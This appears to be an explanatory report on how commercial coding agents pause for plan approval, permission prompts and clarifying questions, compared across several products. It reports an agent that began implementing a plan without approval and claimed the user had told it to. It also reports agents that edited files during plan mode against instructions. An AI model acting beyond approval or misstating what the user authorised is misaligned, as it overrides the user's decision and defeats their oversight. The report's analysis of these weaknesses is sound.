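# Plan modes, approval checkpoints and ask-the-user tools in commercial coding agents

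## What coding agents pause for: plans, permissions and questions

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done or stops for the user. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot, Devin from Cognition and the code editor Cursor all work this way. After a developer types a request in ordinary language, the agent may stop a few times to show a plan, get permission for a command or ask what the developer meant. These stops look similar on screen, each a short text with a choice of answers, but a "yes" means something different in each.

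### The agent loop

The model only produces text, so it cannot open or edit files itself. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like open a file or run the tests. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each request and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then uses to produce its next output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's agent, explains that the cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool.

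Anthropic, in its documentation of the loop inside Claude Code, walks through a small job, repairing the failing tests of a login module. In the first pass the model requests the test command, and the harness returns three failures. In the second it reads the two relevant files. In the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. The fourth pass contains no tool call, only a sentence reporting the fix, so the loop ends. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls, by Anthropic's account, and Bolin writes that an agent might make hundreds before it hands control back. (The two companies use the word "turn" differently. Anthropic means one pass through the loop, while OpenAI means everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, so nobody should compare their counts of turns directly.)

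This cycle can run without a person. To involve one, the harness has to pause the loop, and the natural place to do so is after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. The harness can check the call against a set of rules and then run it, block it or ask the user to approve it. If the user refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call, much as it would receive an error message. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

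The harness can use the same gap for questions. It can give the model an ask-the-user tool that only shows the user a structured question and returns the answer as the tool's result. Anthropic explains in its guide to user input that both kinds of request pause execution until someone responds. At the end of an ordinary exchange, by contrast, the agent has finished. Bolin points out that its closing message can be a follow-up question, but by then the agent may already have changed a lot of code. The user can also interrupt at any time to cancel or redirect the work, but only if they are watching.

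### Three pauses

Plan approval lets the user check the agent's approach before the agent implements it. In plan mode, the agent researches the project and writes a plan, which the user accepts, edits or rejects. Either the agent's instructions or the harness's restrictions keep it from changing the project until the user agrees. Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin present plans differently but pause for the same reason. Microsoft's *Plan Before You Build* (2026), which announces a planning agent for the programming environment Visual Studio, describes a developer who realises only after a dozen file changes that they had a completely different approach in mind. The code works but isn't what the developer wanted, and they could have corrected the approach with one sentence at the planning stage.

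In a permission prompt, the agent asks the user to approve one action, such as a shell command or a file edit. The prompt is meant to prevent damage, but answering it well can require knowledge of the project. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of an agent that proposes to delete every .tmp file in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses those files, so a list of forbidden commands cannot settle it.

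An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants. The useful answer is usually a choice or an explanation, whereas a permission prompt needs only a yes or a no.

The pauses also differ in what triggers them. Rules in the harness trigger permission prompts, so the model cannot skip one by overlooking something. Plan approval usually occurs because the user chose to work in plan mode. Clarifying questions bear most directly on the user's intention, but they also depend most on the model's judgement, because the model asks one only if it recognises that something is missing and considers it worth an interruption.

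### Adding pagination to a product list

Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code*, a guide for users of its code editor, uses the example of asking an agent to add pagination to a project's product-list API, so that the API returns the list in pages instead of all at once. An API is an interface through which other programs, called clients, fetch data. The clients here might be a shop's website, its phone app and a partner's stock system. Microsoft's request is several lines long and includes an instruction to identify the decisions the user needs to make. A developer in a hurry might type only "add pagination to the product-list API".

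A request is underspecified if it leaves open at least one decision that changes what the right code is. That shorter version leaves open at least three.

One is how a client asks for the next page. With offset pagination, the client sends a page number and the database skips the rows before that page. At 20 products a page, getting page three means skipping 40 products and returning the next 20. With cursor pagination, the server gives the client a pointer to a place in the list, and the client sends it back to continue from there. Slack engineers, who moved from offsets to cursors, described the tradeoff in 2017 and wrote that "there isn't a single right answer". Offsets let users see the total and jump to any page, but they are slow on long lists because the database still has to read every row it skips. Cursors stay fast and stable, but users can't see the total or jump to a page.

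The difference can corrupt data without any error message. JSON:API's *"Cursor Pagination" Profile*, a published convention for web APIs, describes what happens when an item disappears while a client is paging by offset. Suppose the client has read products 1 to 20 and the shop then withdraws product 5. Every later product moves up one place, so the old number 21 moves onto the page the client has already read, and page two begins with the old number 22. The client never sees number 21, which hardly matters to a customer browsing shoes but is a bug for a partner copying the whole catalogue.

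The default page size is also an open question. Google's *Pagination*, part of its public API design rules, uses a default of 50 and a maximum of 1,000 in its sample code, but the right number depends on the product. Published conventions also differ on what happens when a client asks for a page larger than the maximum. Under Google's rules the server should return the maximum without an error, while under the JSON:API profile it must return an error.

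The remaining decision is what to send existing clients, which include no pagination parameters in their requests because none existed when their developers wrote them. Google gives the example of a user with 75 items whose program has always received all of them. If the API adds pagination with a default page size of 50, that program receives only the first 50 items and never requests the rest. A default of 100 would cause the same problem once the collection grew past 100. Google therefore classes adding pagination to an existing method as a backwards-incompatible change. The alternative, which Microsoft's longer request calls for, is to keep sending the full list to any client that does not ask for pages. Old clients then continue to download the whole catalogue, however large it gets. An agent following Google's rule on defaults would write different code from one following Microsoft's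 instruction, but both could accurately report that they had added pagination.

### Hidden assumptions

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a study of what models decide on their own when they write code, gives a formal definition that fits this case. A proposition counts as an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

- The user's request does not state it.
- The code behaves as if it held.
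- At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but produce meaningfully different code, which Wu takes to mean different observable behaviour on at least one permitted input.

Choosing cursors over offsets meets all of these conditions, but naming a variable inside the function fails the last, because no client could tell the difference. A hidden assumption is a decision that the agent makes on such an open point without telling the user. If the agent tells the user that the default page will hold 50 products, that decision is no longer hidden, though it may still be a bad one.

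People often leave such gaps in requests to each other without trouble. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, observe that a colleague asked for a "fast" database query will probably ask how fast, while a coding agent may fill the gap itself. A practitioner they interviewed described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't". Claudino and colleagues add that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

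An agent can fill some gaps by research. For example, it can check whether the project's order list already uses cursors and, if so, do the same. But it can't check whether a partner's stock system still fetches the whole product list every night, because the partner's code is not in the project. Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of information is missing from the prompt and that no model, however capable, can produce it. Someone has to supply it, so the agent's loop has to stop.

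Here is how a plan or a question could bring each of the three decisions into the open. The wording is invented.

| Open decision | A plan line that would expose it | A question that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Offset or cursor | "Add a page number parameter and skip earlier rows with an offset." | "Do clients need to jump to a given page, or only to read the list in order?" |
| Default page size | "Return 50 products if the request names no size." | "How many products should a page hold by default?" |
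| Requests without parameters | "Existing requests will receive the first page only." | "Should clients that send no parameters still get the whole list?" |

A plan does this only if it is detailed enough. The outline in Microsoft's guide includes a step to add optional pagination parameters and another to preserve behaviour for existing clients. That covers the last row of the table. But the outline doesn't mention offsets or cursors, or give a page size, so a user could approve it and learn the pagination method and page size only from the finished code. It is only an outline, and the guide tells users to agree on the pagination approach and defaults before the agent finalises the plan, then check that assumptions and unresolved choices are explicit. To do that check, users have to notice what is missing.

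Wu draws on earlier work by Stoica and colleagues, who observed that an agent facing an ambiguous request can either ask the user or state the assumptions behind its answer. Wu's objection to questions is that they deal with what might matter, while stated assumptions show what the model actually decided. A plan falls somewhere between the two because it states decisions, but the agent writes it before the code, and some decisions come up only during coding.

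Permission prompts are different because approving one doesn't settle any design choices. Suppose the user skips the plan, the agent asks no question, and the harness shows a prompt to edit `products.py`. The user should approve it because the product-list API lives in that file. That is true whether the agent is about to use offsets or cursors, whether the page will hold 20 products or 100, and whether the partner's system will keep its full list or lose part of it. Approving the later prompts, to edit the test file and run the tests, doesn't settle these choices either, since the tests can pass because the agent wrote them to match its own choices.

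Some permission prompts show the proposed change line by line, so a careful reader could find the default of 50 there. But the user would have to spot a product decision in the code, and remember a partner's program that the code doesn't mention, while deciding whether to allow an edit. Permission prompts are still needed after the user approves a plan. Microsoft notes that "Approving a plan and approving tool actions are separate decisions". An agent following a sound pagination plan could still run its tests against the live product database.

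### Whether anyone is still judging

Two questions about these pauses are whether they reveal hidden assumptions and whether people still judge what they approve. A plan can reveal an assumption by stating in its fourth line that old clients' data will be lost, but the partner's stock system will still break if the user approves the plan without reading it.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with repeated approval requests. Wang and colleagues argue that one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines". This is a position paper, and the phrase expresses a worry more than a measured result, but experimenters have since tested how readily people click through. Rubber-stamp approval is approval given without assessing what is being approved. Fatigue is one cause, but a user can also rubber-stamp the first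 plan of the day out of trust, haste or an inability to follow it. A fast approval proves little by itself, because an experienced developer can judge a request to run the test suite in a second, though a quick yes to a forty-line plan is much more suspicious.

The evidence on both questions comes from several kinds of sources, each with limits. Product documentation explains what a pause is for and which settings control it, but not whether anyone reads what it shows. In a benchmark, researchers can remove a known detail from a task and see whether the agent asks for it, but the "user" who answers is often a second language model that has the full specification and never gets tired. In experiments with people, researchers can plant a harmful action and count who approves it, though usually in an artificial task where participants have little to lose. Usage logs cover real work on a large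 scale, but they show what users clicked and not why. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, counts a misreading of the developer's intention only where the developer visibly objects, because anything more would mean "inferring private developer cognition", so its count excludes assumptions that nobody noticed. Interviews and surveys can recover people's reasons, as far as people remember and admit them. Direct observation catches habits that people would not report, but only on a small scale. Users' complaints reveal failures that no researcher thought to test for, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate, since people for whom the pause worked seldom write in.

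## Plan review in Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin

All four products can research a project and write a plan before they change any code. They differ in what stops the agent from editing files during planning, how much control the user has over the plan, and what happens if the user never answers. The companies revise these details often, so a description from 2025 may be out of date.

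### Claude Code

As of November 2026, a new Claude Code session in a terminal normally starts in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. To switch to plan mode, the user presses Shift+Tab three times to step through the permission modes. A developer can also type `/plan` in front of a single request, such as the one to add pagination to the product-list API, and a team can make plan mode the default for a project's terminal sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in plan mode reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but doesn't edit the source code.

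Much of what outsiders know about the instructions behind this comes from users who extracted them from the software. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, went through the implementation in December of that year and found a prompt with four phases:

1. Initial understanding: the agent reads the relevant code and asks the user questions about the request.
2. Design: it works out an approach, using the file names, requirements and constraints it has gathered.
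3. Review: it reads the most important files more closely, checks the plan against the original request and asks any remaining questions.
4. Final plan: it writes up the approach it recommends, with the paths of the main files it will change.

*Claude Code Plan Mode Prompt*, published by danjutan, contains the full text of the prompt from version 2.0.76. The agent can hand parts of the work to subagents, which are separate runs of the model with narrower tasks. Subagents search the code in the first phase. For most tasks, at least one more then works on the design, partly to consider alternatives. A complex task can have several design subagents with different priorities, and the suggested priorities for a new feature are simplicity, performance and maintainability. A closing instruction allows the agent to end its turn only by asking the user a question or submitting the plan.

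The plan is a Markdown file, and Ronacher found no further structure in it. To submit the plan, the model calls a tool without passing it the plan text. The harness reads the file from disk and shows it to the user, so the user reviews the same file that the agent will work from. Claude Code keeps these files in `~/.claude/plans/` by default. By April 2026, it was naming them after the user's prompt, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*.

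Ronacher found that the agent still had its editing tools in plan mode, though he had expected them to be removed. It used one to write the plan file, and only an instruction, with periodic reminders, kept it from editing anything else. This is a weaker guarantee than removing the tools, because a model can fail to follow an instruction.

Anthropic now describes a stricter plan mode, in which Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The exception is interactive terminal sessions where the user could switch to bypass permissions, the mode that turns off nearly all permission prompts. In those sessions the model is still told to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file anyway, the edit goes through without a prompt. According to Anthropic, a launch option that only adds bypass mode to the Shift+Tab cycle is enough to lift the block, even if the user hasn't switched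 to that mode.

Ronacher's finding therefore still applies to one kind of session, and he writes that he usually gives the agent all permissions. His inspection doesn't settle whether Claude Code would have refused an edit in an ordinary session in 2025, because a harness can offer a tool and still reject some calls to it. Anthropic's training lesson for engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, states too broadly that Claude cannot edit files until they accept the plan, and doesn't mention the exception.

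Shell commands need a separate rule because they can change files too. Where auto mode is available, the automatic reviewer approves or blocks these commands during planning unless the user turns that setting off. In other sessions, except bypass sessions, the user gets a prompt for any command outside a built-in read-only set.

When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let the agent start work in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning with comments. The user can also press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

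Approving a plan in Claude Code therefore also sets the permissions for carrying it out. A developer who picks the first option to accept, say, offset pagination also agrees to let the rest of the work run without routine permission prompts. If auto mode isn't available, the first option accepts file edits automatically instead. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, it turns off further prompts for the session. The same approval of pagination can thus grant quite different levels of trust, although the option's label states what it will do.

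In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so Anthropic tells users to press Esc first. A developer who means to back out can start the implementation by mistake, and a log of approvals would presumably record that as an approval.

If the user doesn't respond to a plan, the agent waits. Anthropic documents a two-minute countdown for certain dangerous deletions, after which Claude Code refuses the command, but it describes no countdown for plans.

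### Cursor

Cursor users also reach plan mode with Shift+Tab. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode* documentation page as of May 2026, the editor suggests the mode when a request contains keywords that indicate a complex task. A short, routine-sounding request to add pagination may not trigger the suggestion, even though the request leaves several decisions open.

Cursor's agent asks questions, researches the project and writes the plan. The documentation lists the questions first, while the company's help page, *Plan mode*, lists the research first. Both orders can occur in one session. In the forum thread *Linear integration*, a Cursor employee said that the agent can ask one round of questions before it writes code and another after it has scanned the relevant files. The later round can bring up problems that aren't visible in the request, such as a project that uses cursor pagination for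 its order list and offset pagination for its customer list.

Cursor opens the plan as a Markdown file that the user can edit directly or change through the chat. Clicking Build starts the coding. Plans are saved in the user's home directory by default, and a "Save to workspace" button moves them into the project folder, where colleagues can find them.

When the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. Cursor says this is often faster than correcting the agent through follow-up requests, though it gives no figures. The advice is sensible, but it also implies that a user can approve a plan and discover what it left open only after seeing the wrong code.

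Neither page explains how Cursor keeps the agent from editing during planning. Posts on the company's forum suggest that it has relied at least partly on instructions to the model. In *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*, a user quoted a reminder from the session telling the model not to make any edits until explicitly instructed to. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Carlos_Pineiro reported an edit, and a Cursor employee called it a known issue and recommended starting a fresh chat because the constraint was more reliable early in a session. If the harness had removed the editing tool, the length of the session wouldn't matter, but a model can follow an instruction less reliably as the conversation grows. Cursor later reported a fix, but the forum posts don't show whether it changed the mechanism or only the wording.

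Another bug affected the approval step. Cursor staff confirmed in *AI implementing plans without acceptance* that the agent had gone straight from planning to implementation. The agent's output also included a claim that the user had told it to implement the plan. Staff said the agent is supposed to wait for explicit approval, so it shouldn't proceed when the user doesn't respond. It hasn't always waited, and a few forum threads can't show how often it failed to.

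Plan mode is harder to reach when the agent runs in the cloud. According to the Linear thread, users can plan with a cloud agent if they start it from the editor's Agents Window or if a program starts it through Cursor's API and requests plan mode. The web page for cloud agents didn't offer the mode at the time of the reply. Agents that picked up tickets from Linear, a project-tracking service, started coding at once. The user who opened the thread complained that this led to wrong assumptions and code that the team often had to throw away. Skipping planning also suits tickets poorly, since a ticket's author may have written it weeks earlier for a colleague who could ask about it.

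### GitHub Copilot

GitHub added plan review to the terminal version of Copilot in January 2026, along with a tool for asking the user questions and a separate panel for the plan. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, followed in May with Copilot's planning agent for Visual Studio. The agent scans the code with read-only tools and saves each plan as a Markdown file in the project's `.copilot/plans/` folder. For straightforward tasks, it drafts the plan without asking questions first.

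As of November 2026, the most detailed account of plan review is Microsoft's guide for VS Code. The developer types `/plan` and the request, and answers questions while the agent does its research. A card titled Review Plan then appears, from which the developer can open the full plan, edit it, or comment on particular lines. Submitting comments requests a revision and doesn't approve the plan. In the guide's pagination example, the sample feedback is to keep the response format unchanged and add a compatibility check for requests without pagination parameters.

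VS Code disables approval until the developer submits or clears any pending feedback. Without this lock, as in a simple yes-or-no dialog, a developer could write "what do old clients get?" beside one step, find the rest of the plan unremarkable, and approve it, forgetting the comment. The agent would then start coding without ever receiving it. The lock helps only developers who read the plan and find a problem. The other three companies don't describe such a lock in their planning documentation.

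Depending on the session, the card can offer four options. "Implement Plan" starts the work, and "Reject" declines the plan. "Approve Plan Only" accepts the plan without starting the work, so the developer can switch models before coding. Microsoft suggests planning with a capable model and implementing with a cheaper one, but warns that retries can cancel out the savings. "Implement with Autopilot" lets the agent continue on its own, though a separate approval level still determines which actions need confirmation.

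Microsoft says that approving a plan and approving tool actions are separate decisions. In Claude Code, the first approval option covers both. An older version of the agent software in VS Code, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027, also combines them, with a button that starts implementation and automatically approves file edits, terminal commands and calls to outside tools.

Microsoft is less clear about what blocks edits during planning. It notes that a developer can ask an ordinary agent for a plan and tell it not to change any files, but that this only guides the agent's behaviour and doesn't change the session's permissions. The planning agent in the older software has read-only access to the project by default, and developers can widen it by adding tools. The guide doesn't explain what blocks edits in the current version's plan mode. It mentions no timer, and implementation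 begins when the developer chooses an action on the card.

### Devin

Devin runs in the cloud, often while the user is busy with something else, and doesn't require the user to choose a planning mode. Cognition introduced Devin's planning feature in *Devin 2.0* (April 2025) and promised that each session would open within seconds with relevant files, findings and a preliminary plan the user could modify. By July 2026, Cognition's *Interactive Planning* described a quick assessment that lists files, findings and questions about the implementation, typically followed by a more detailed plan.

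Devin's plan often includes code citations, which link to the code behind the agent's statements. If Devin writes in its plan that the order list already uses offsets, the developer can click the link and check. Citations make it easier to catch a misreading of the code, but they don't cover facts outside it, such as a partner copying the catalogue every night.

Devin's first assessment may also miss very recent changes and work on other branches, because it searches an index of the project's main branch, the shared version of the code. If a colleague is moving the order list from offsets to cursors on another branch, Devin's first findings could cite offsets as the project's convention, with an accurate link to the code. Cognition says Devin can explore other branches later in planning.

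Devin also rates its own confidence as green, yellow or red, a feature introduced in Cognition's announcement *Devin 2.1* (15 May 2025). It gives a rating at the start of a session, after it creates a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks clarifying questions, and the user's answers can raise the rating. Cognition reports that green-rated tasks were twice as likely as red-rated ones to end in a merged pull request.

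That figure is hard to interpret because Cognition gives neither the number of tasks nor the underlying rates. "Twice as likely" could mean 80% against 40%, or 20% against 10%. Easy tasks probably earn more green ratings and more merges. If so, the ratings would help users choose what to give Devin, but the figure wouldn't show that they detect misunderstandings. A merged pull request can also contain a hidden assumption. A pagination change with a default of 50 could pass its tests and get merged, then break the partner's copy that night.

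Cognition has published two accounts of what Devin does when the user doesn't respond to a plan. According to its documentation, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback by default and then proceeds. Users can adjust this in the settings, or click "Wait for my approval" to hold the agent. According to the Devin 2.1 announcement, Devin waits for approval when it is unsure about its plan and otherwise proceeds automatically, taking feedback as it works. Cognition also said in the announcement that it would deprecate the setting, and that users could instead tell Devin to wait or record a standing preference.

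Devin's default in mid-2026 is probably to wait thirty seconds, since the documentation is more than a year newer than the other account and still describes the setting. The page may be out of date, though, as it doesn't mention the confidence ratings. Both accounts could also be true if Devin uses a timer for confident plans and waits indefinitely on the rest. Either way, Devin can start coding from a plan that nobody has read, so users who need it to wait for approval should ask for that.

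A thirty-second timer gives a reviewer enough time to read about 120 words, at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, but not to open a citation or check whether something is missing. When the timer runs out, nobody has approved the plan, and a missing approval is easier to spot in a record than a careless one.

Waiting only when the agent is unsure has a better rationale. Users review only plans with a known doubt, and with fewer interruptions they might read those plans more carefully. But this approach works much less well for hidden assumptions than for doubts the agent can report. An agent that has overlooked the old clients has no reason to be unsure about them. Adding pagination is a familiar job, so Devin could rate its plan green and go ahead.

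### How the workflows compare

Other products have adopted similar designs. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, describe a plan mode that limits Google's terminal agent to a subset of its tools and lets it write only its own plan files. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent can switch to planning by itself when a task looks ambiguous. Claude Code could do the same when Ronacher inspected it, because the model could call a tool to enter plan mode. Automatic switching helps developers who type a hurried request without thinking of planning, provided the model recognises the ambiguity.

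| Product and date | How planning starts | What holds back edits | Where the plan is | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Shift+Tab, `/plan` or a project default | A block in the harness; only instructions in terminal sessions with bypass permissions available | Markdown file in the home directory | Waits |
| Cursor, May 2026 | Shift+Tab, sometimes after a suggestion | Mechanism not documented; forum reports point to instructions | Editable Markdown file in the home directory, or in the project if the user moves it | Should wait for a click on Build |
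| Copilot in VS Code, November 2026 | `/plan` or the mode picker | Mechanism not documented for the current version | Plan file that opens from the review card | Waits for a choice on the card |
| Devin, July 2026 | Automatically, at the start of a session | No separate block documented | In the session, with links to code | Proceeds after thirty seconds by default |
| Gemini CLI, March 2026 | Shift+Tab, `/plan` or a request in words | A restricted set of tools | The agent's internal plan files | Not documented |

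### What a written plan leaves out

A plan shows the user the decisions that the agent made before coding and wrote down. These can include assumptions that the agent didn't recognise as assumptions or know were important. For example, if the plan includes "return 50 products by default", a developer who remembers a partner's stock system can object, even though the agent knew nothing about the partner.

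The prompt that Ronacher found required the agent, in its last phase, to include "only your recommended approach, not all alternatives". In the longer version that danjutan published, subagents may already have compared several designs by then. For example, one might have proposed offset pagination for simplicity and another cursor pagination for reliability. The user would receive a plan to use offsets, with no sign that the agent had considered anything else. A developer who knows both methods could still question the choice, but one who has never heard of cursor pagination would see a reasonable plan and not learn that offsets can cause products to go missing between pages.

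There is a case for leaving alternatives out of the plan. The same prompt called for a plan concise enough to scan quickly, and one that discussed every option would be longer and probably get less attention. The agent could also ask the user about open choices earlier, in the first and third phases, so that the plan only had to record the decisions. But if the agent chooses between offsets and cursors without asking, the user sees neither a question nor an alternative.

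Anthropic has since revised these instructions. *System Reminder*, an unofficial Chinese translation of a prompt extracted from version 2.1.63, instructs the agent to plan with the user, ask about any decision it can't make alone, and add its findings to the plan file as it goes. The translation is weak evidence and doesn't show which users received that prompt, but it suggests that the four phases of December 2025 may no longer govern every planning session.

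Both Anthropic and Microsoft expect users to make up for what a plan omits. Anthropic's lesson tells engineers to ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude decided against. The model's answer may include options that it never weighed while planning, which is fine for this purpose, since the developer needs to know what the options are. Microsoft's checklist for reviewers has four parts:

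- The plan solves the requested problem and leaves out unrelated changes.
- It names the affected files and reuses patterns that the project already has.
- It makes assumptions, dependencies and unresolved choices explicit.
- Its tests would show that the change works and breaks nothing that exists.

A reader can check the first two against the request and the code. The third is harder to check, because nothing in the plan shows that an assumption was left out. The fourth can help indirectly, since someone who asks which test covers old clients may discover that the plan doesn't specify what old clients should receive.

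Anthropic's own sample plan shows how easily a plan can omit a decision that affects users. The task is to let insurance customers check the status of their claims online. The plan names three files, puts the work in order, describes the tests and lists one risk. An existing service accepts only 50 requests per second, so the new status panel must cache its data, which means storing a copy and showing it for a while instead of fetching the data again. The plan doesn't specify how long to keep the copy. Nobody would notice a one-minute cache, but with a one-day cache a customer could read that a claim is still pending hours after the insurer rejected it. Both versions would follow the plan. It is a short teaching example, but it has a section on risks and still leaves this open.

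The lesson also says engineers should keep revising a plan until someone who has never seen the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone, a standard that would catch such gaps. If one such person could build a cache that lasts a minute and another a cache that lasts a day, the plan isn't finished. This is close to Wu's definition of an implicit assumption, where another reading of the request leads to different behaviour. But a plan that meets the standard is longer, and reading it with two possible implementations in mind is more work than scanning for mistakes.

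The standard is also useful when the agent loses the conversation. In VS Code, a developer can attach a saved plan to a new session, and Microsoft notes that this doesn't transfer the whole conversation. Claude Code has an optional setting that adds a choice to approve the plan and clear the planning context. Suppose the developer said, in answer to a question during planning, that old clients must keep the full list. If the plan leaves this out, the agent that writes the code won't have that answer and will have to make the decision again.

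Other decisions come up only once the agent is writing code. It may find that some products have the same creation date, so sorting by date gives no stable order and it needs another rule to break ties. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan starts auto mode. Anthropic states that this mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though it still asks when the user's prompt or a skill explicitly relies on such questions. A developer who chooses this option because the plan looks complete also makes the agent less likely to ask about anything the plan missed.

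For this reason, Anthropic's lesson suggests keeping the plan after approval. The engineer commits it to the project as `plan.md`, updates it whenever the implementation departs from it, and has the finished change checked against it in a later review. That review could catch an agent that switched from offset to cursor pagination halfway through. It would be unlikely to catch a default of 50 products per page if the plan never mentioned a page size, because the code would not contradict the plan.

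## Question tools: how agents put choices to the user

Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all give the model a tool for asking the user questions, which shows a short list of answers to pick from. For example, an agent can ask how many products a page should hold, so the user doesn't have to notice that the plan omits the page size. The tools look alike, but they behave differently when no user is there to answer, and none of them can make a model ask about something it has overlooked.

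### How AskUserQuestion works

In Claude Code the tool is AskUserQuestion. Suppose the agent has started on the product list and can't tell whether to use offsets or cursors. According to Anthropic, the exchange then runs like this:

1. The model calls the tool. The call contains a list of questions, each with the text to display, the options, and a field named `multiSelect` that determines whether the user can pick more than one.
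2. The harness shows the questions and pauses the agent.
3. The user picks an option or types a different answer.
4. The harness returns the answers to the model as the result of the tool call, and the loop continues.

Each call can include one to four questions with two to four options each, so the agent could ask about all three open pagination decisions at once. Users who don't like the options can type their own answer under "Other". Anthropic says that Claude Code passes typed answers to the model in neutral wording so that it follows what the user wrote, even if they ask it to wait or explain first. This helps a developer who has never heard of cursor pagination and needs to ask what it is before choosing.

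By default, the question stays open until the user answers. Users can set a timer of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. When it runs out, Claude Code submits any options the user had already selected and tells the model that the user may be away. The model then continues on its own judgement and can ask again later. The timer never runs in background sessions, so an unanswered question there can hold up the work overnight.

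Companies can build their own applications on the same agent with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a programming toolkit, but the application has to display the agent's questions itself. If developers restrict the agent to a list of tools, they must include AskUserQuestion for it to ask clarifying questions. A read-only agent that is allowed only to search and read files, for example, cannot ask them.

Subagents can't use the tool, and the main agent normally receives only their final results. If a subagent designs the pagination change and chooses offsets, it can't ask the user about that decision, and its result may not show that there was a choice to make.

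### Two designs that Anthropic dropped

Claude could ask questions in plain text before the tool existed. In Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, published in April 2026, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team writes that answering them felt unnecessarily slow. He describes two attempts to make it faster.

The team first added a list of questions to the tool Claude uses to submit a plan. This was the easiest change to make, but it confused the model, which had to submit a plan and questions about it at the same time. The user's answers could contradict the plan. Suppose the plan uses offset pagination, one of the questions lets the user choose between offsets and cursors, and the user picks cursors and approves the plan. It is unclear what the user has approved, or whether the model should submit a second plan.

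Next, the team told Claude to write its questions in a fixed text format that the software could turn into a dialog, for example bullet points with the alternatives in brackets. Claude usually managed this, but it sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format for ordinary prose, which the software couldn't turn into a dialog.

A separate tool avoids both problems. The model can call it at any time, including before there is a plan to contradict, and the harness receives the question and its options as separate fields. Shihipar adds that Claude "seemed to like calling this tool" and that its outputs worked well. He gives no figures, so this is a developer's impression, and it mostly concerns how easily the model can ask and the user can answer, not whether Claude asks about the right things.

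### Copilot's two question tools

The terminal version of Copilot has a tool named `ask_user`. GitHub introduced it with plan mode, to confirm assumptions about a feature's scope and get the user's input on design decisions, but the agent can also ask questions in ordinary sessions. The `--allow-all` option turns off permission prompts, but the agent still stops at decision points to ask the user. A separate option, `--no-ask-user`, turns off clarifying questions, and GitHub explains that the agent must then make decisions on its own. Turning off only the permission prompts is reasonable for someone working in a disposable copy of a project.

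In autopilot mode, the terminal agent works through a task without waiting for the user after each step. GitHub warns that the agent may struggle with vague or ambiguous instructions and produce changes that need more work before they are usable. It suggests writing a detailed plan with the agent first, then switching to autopilot. That way, the agent can at least ask its questions while the user is still there.

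VS Code's own question tool, askQuestions, first appeared as an experiment in the release notes *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (Microsoft, 2026). The agent can offer single or multiple choice, accept free text and highlight a recommended answer, according to Microsoft's changelog, *GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code*. Microsoft moved the tool into the editor's core in the next release, which made it more reliable when users cancel a request, according to *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (Microsoft, 2026). Users can also send the agent a message without dismissing the question first.

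The tool works in ordinary chat sessions, but whether a person gets to answer depends on the mode. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* explains that under the Bypass Approvals setting, the agent runs every tool without asking permission but stops and waits if it has a question that requires a decision. Under Autopilot, it answers such questions itself. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) repeated this distinction from Microsoft's documentation in March. Microsoft has since renamed the permission levels and turned Autopilot into an agent mode, but its *Manage approvals and permissions* still lists automatic responses to questions "that would otherwise block progress" among Autopilot's functions.

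In VS Code, Copilot's Autopilot answers the agent's questions in place of the developer. A developer who chooses "Implement with Autopilot" on the plan review card lets it answer any question that comes up during coding, such as what old clients should receive. Microsoft doesn't explain how Autopilot chooses its answers, but when the agent needs a fact that only the developer knows, Autopilot's answer is a guess.

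### Cursor's question picker

Cursor at first offered its question picker only in Plan mode and Debug mode. Cursor's *2.4 · Changelog* announced that the picker would work in every conversation, and that the agent could now keep reading files, making edits and running commands while it waited, then use the answer when it arrived. Cursor presented this as a way to make progress on the parts of a task that the agent could handle independently, but the model has to know which parts those are. If it asks whether to paginate with offsets or cursors and meanwhile writes the database query with offsets, the answer may come too late to save any work.

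Cursor seems to have stopped letting its agent keep working while it waits for an answer, although its documentation still describes that behavior. In June 2026, a user complained in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that questions expired while the user was typing an answer, and that the text was lost. A staff member replied that recent builds had no timer and that the panel would block the agent for as long as necessary. The user then tested it three times on a build that should have included the change, and all three questions timed out. The agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have".

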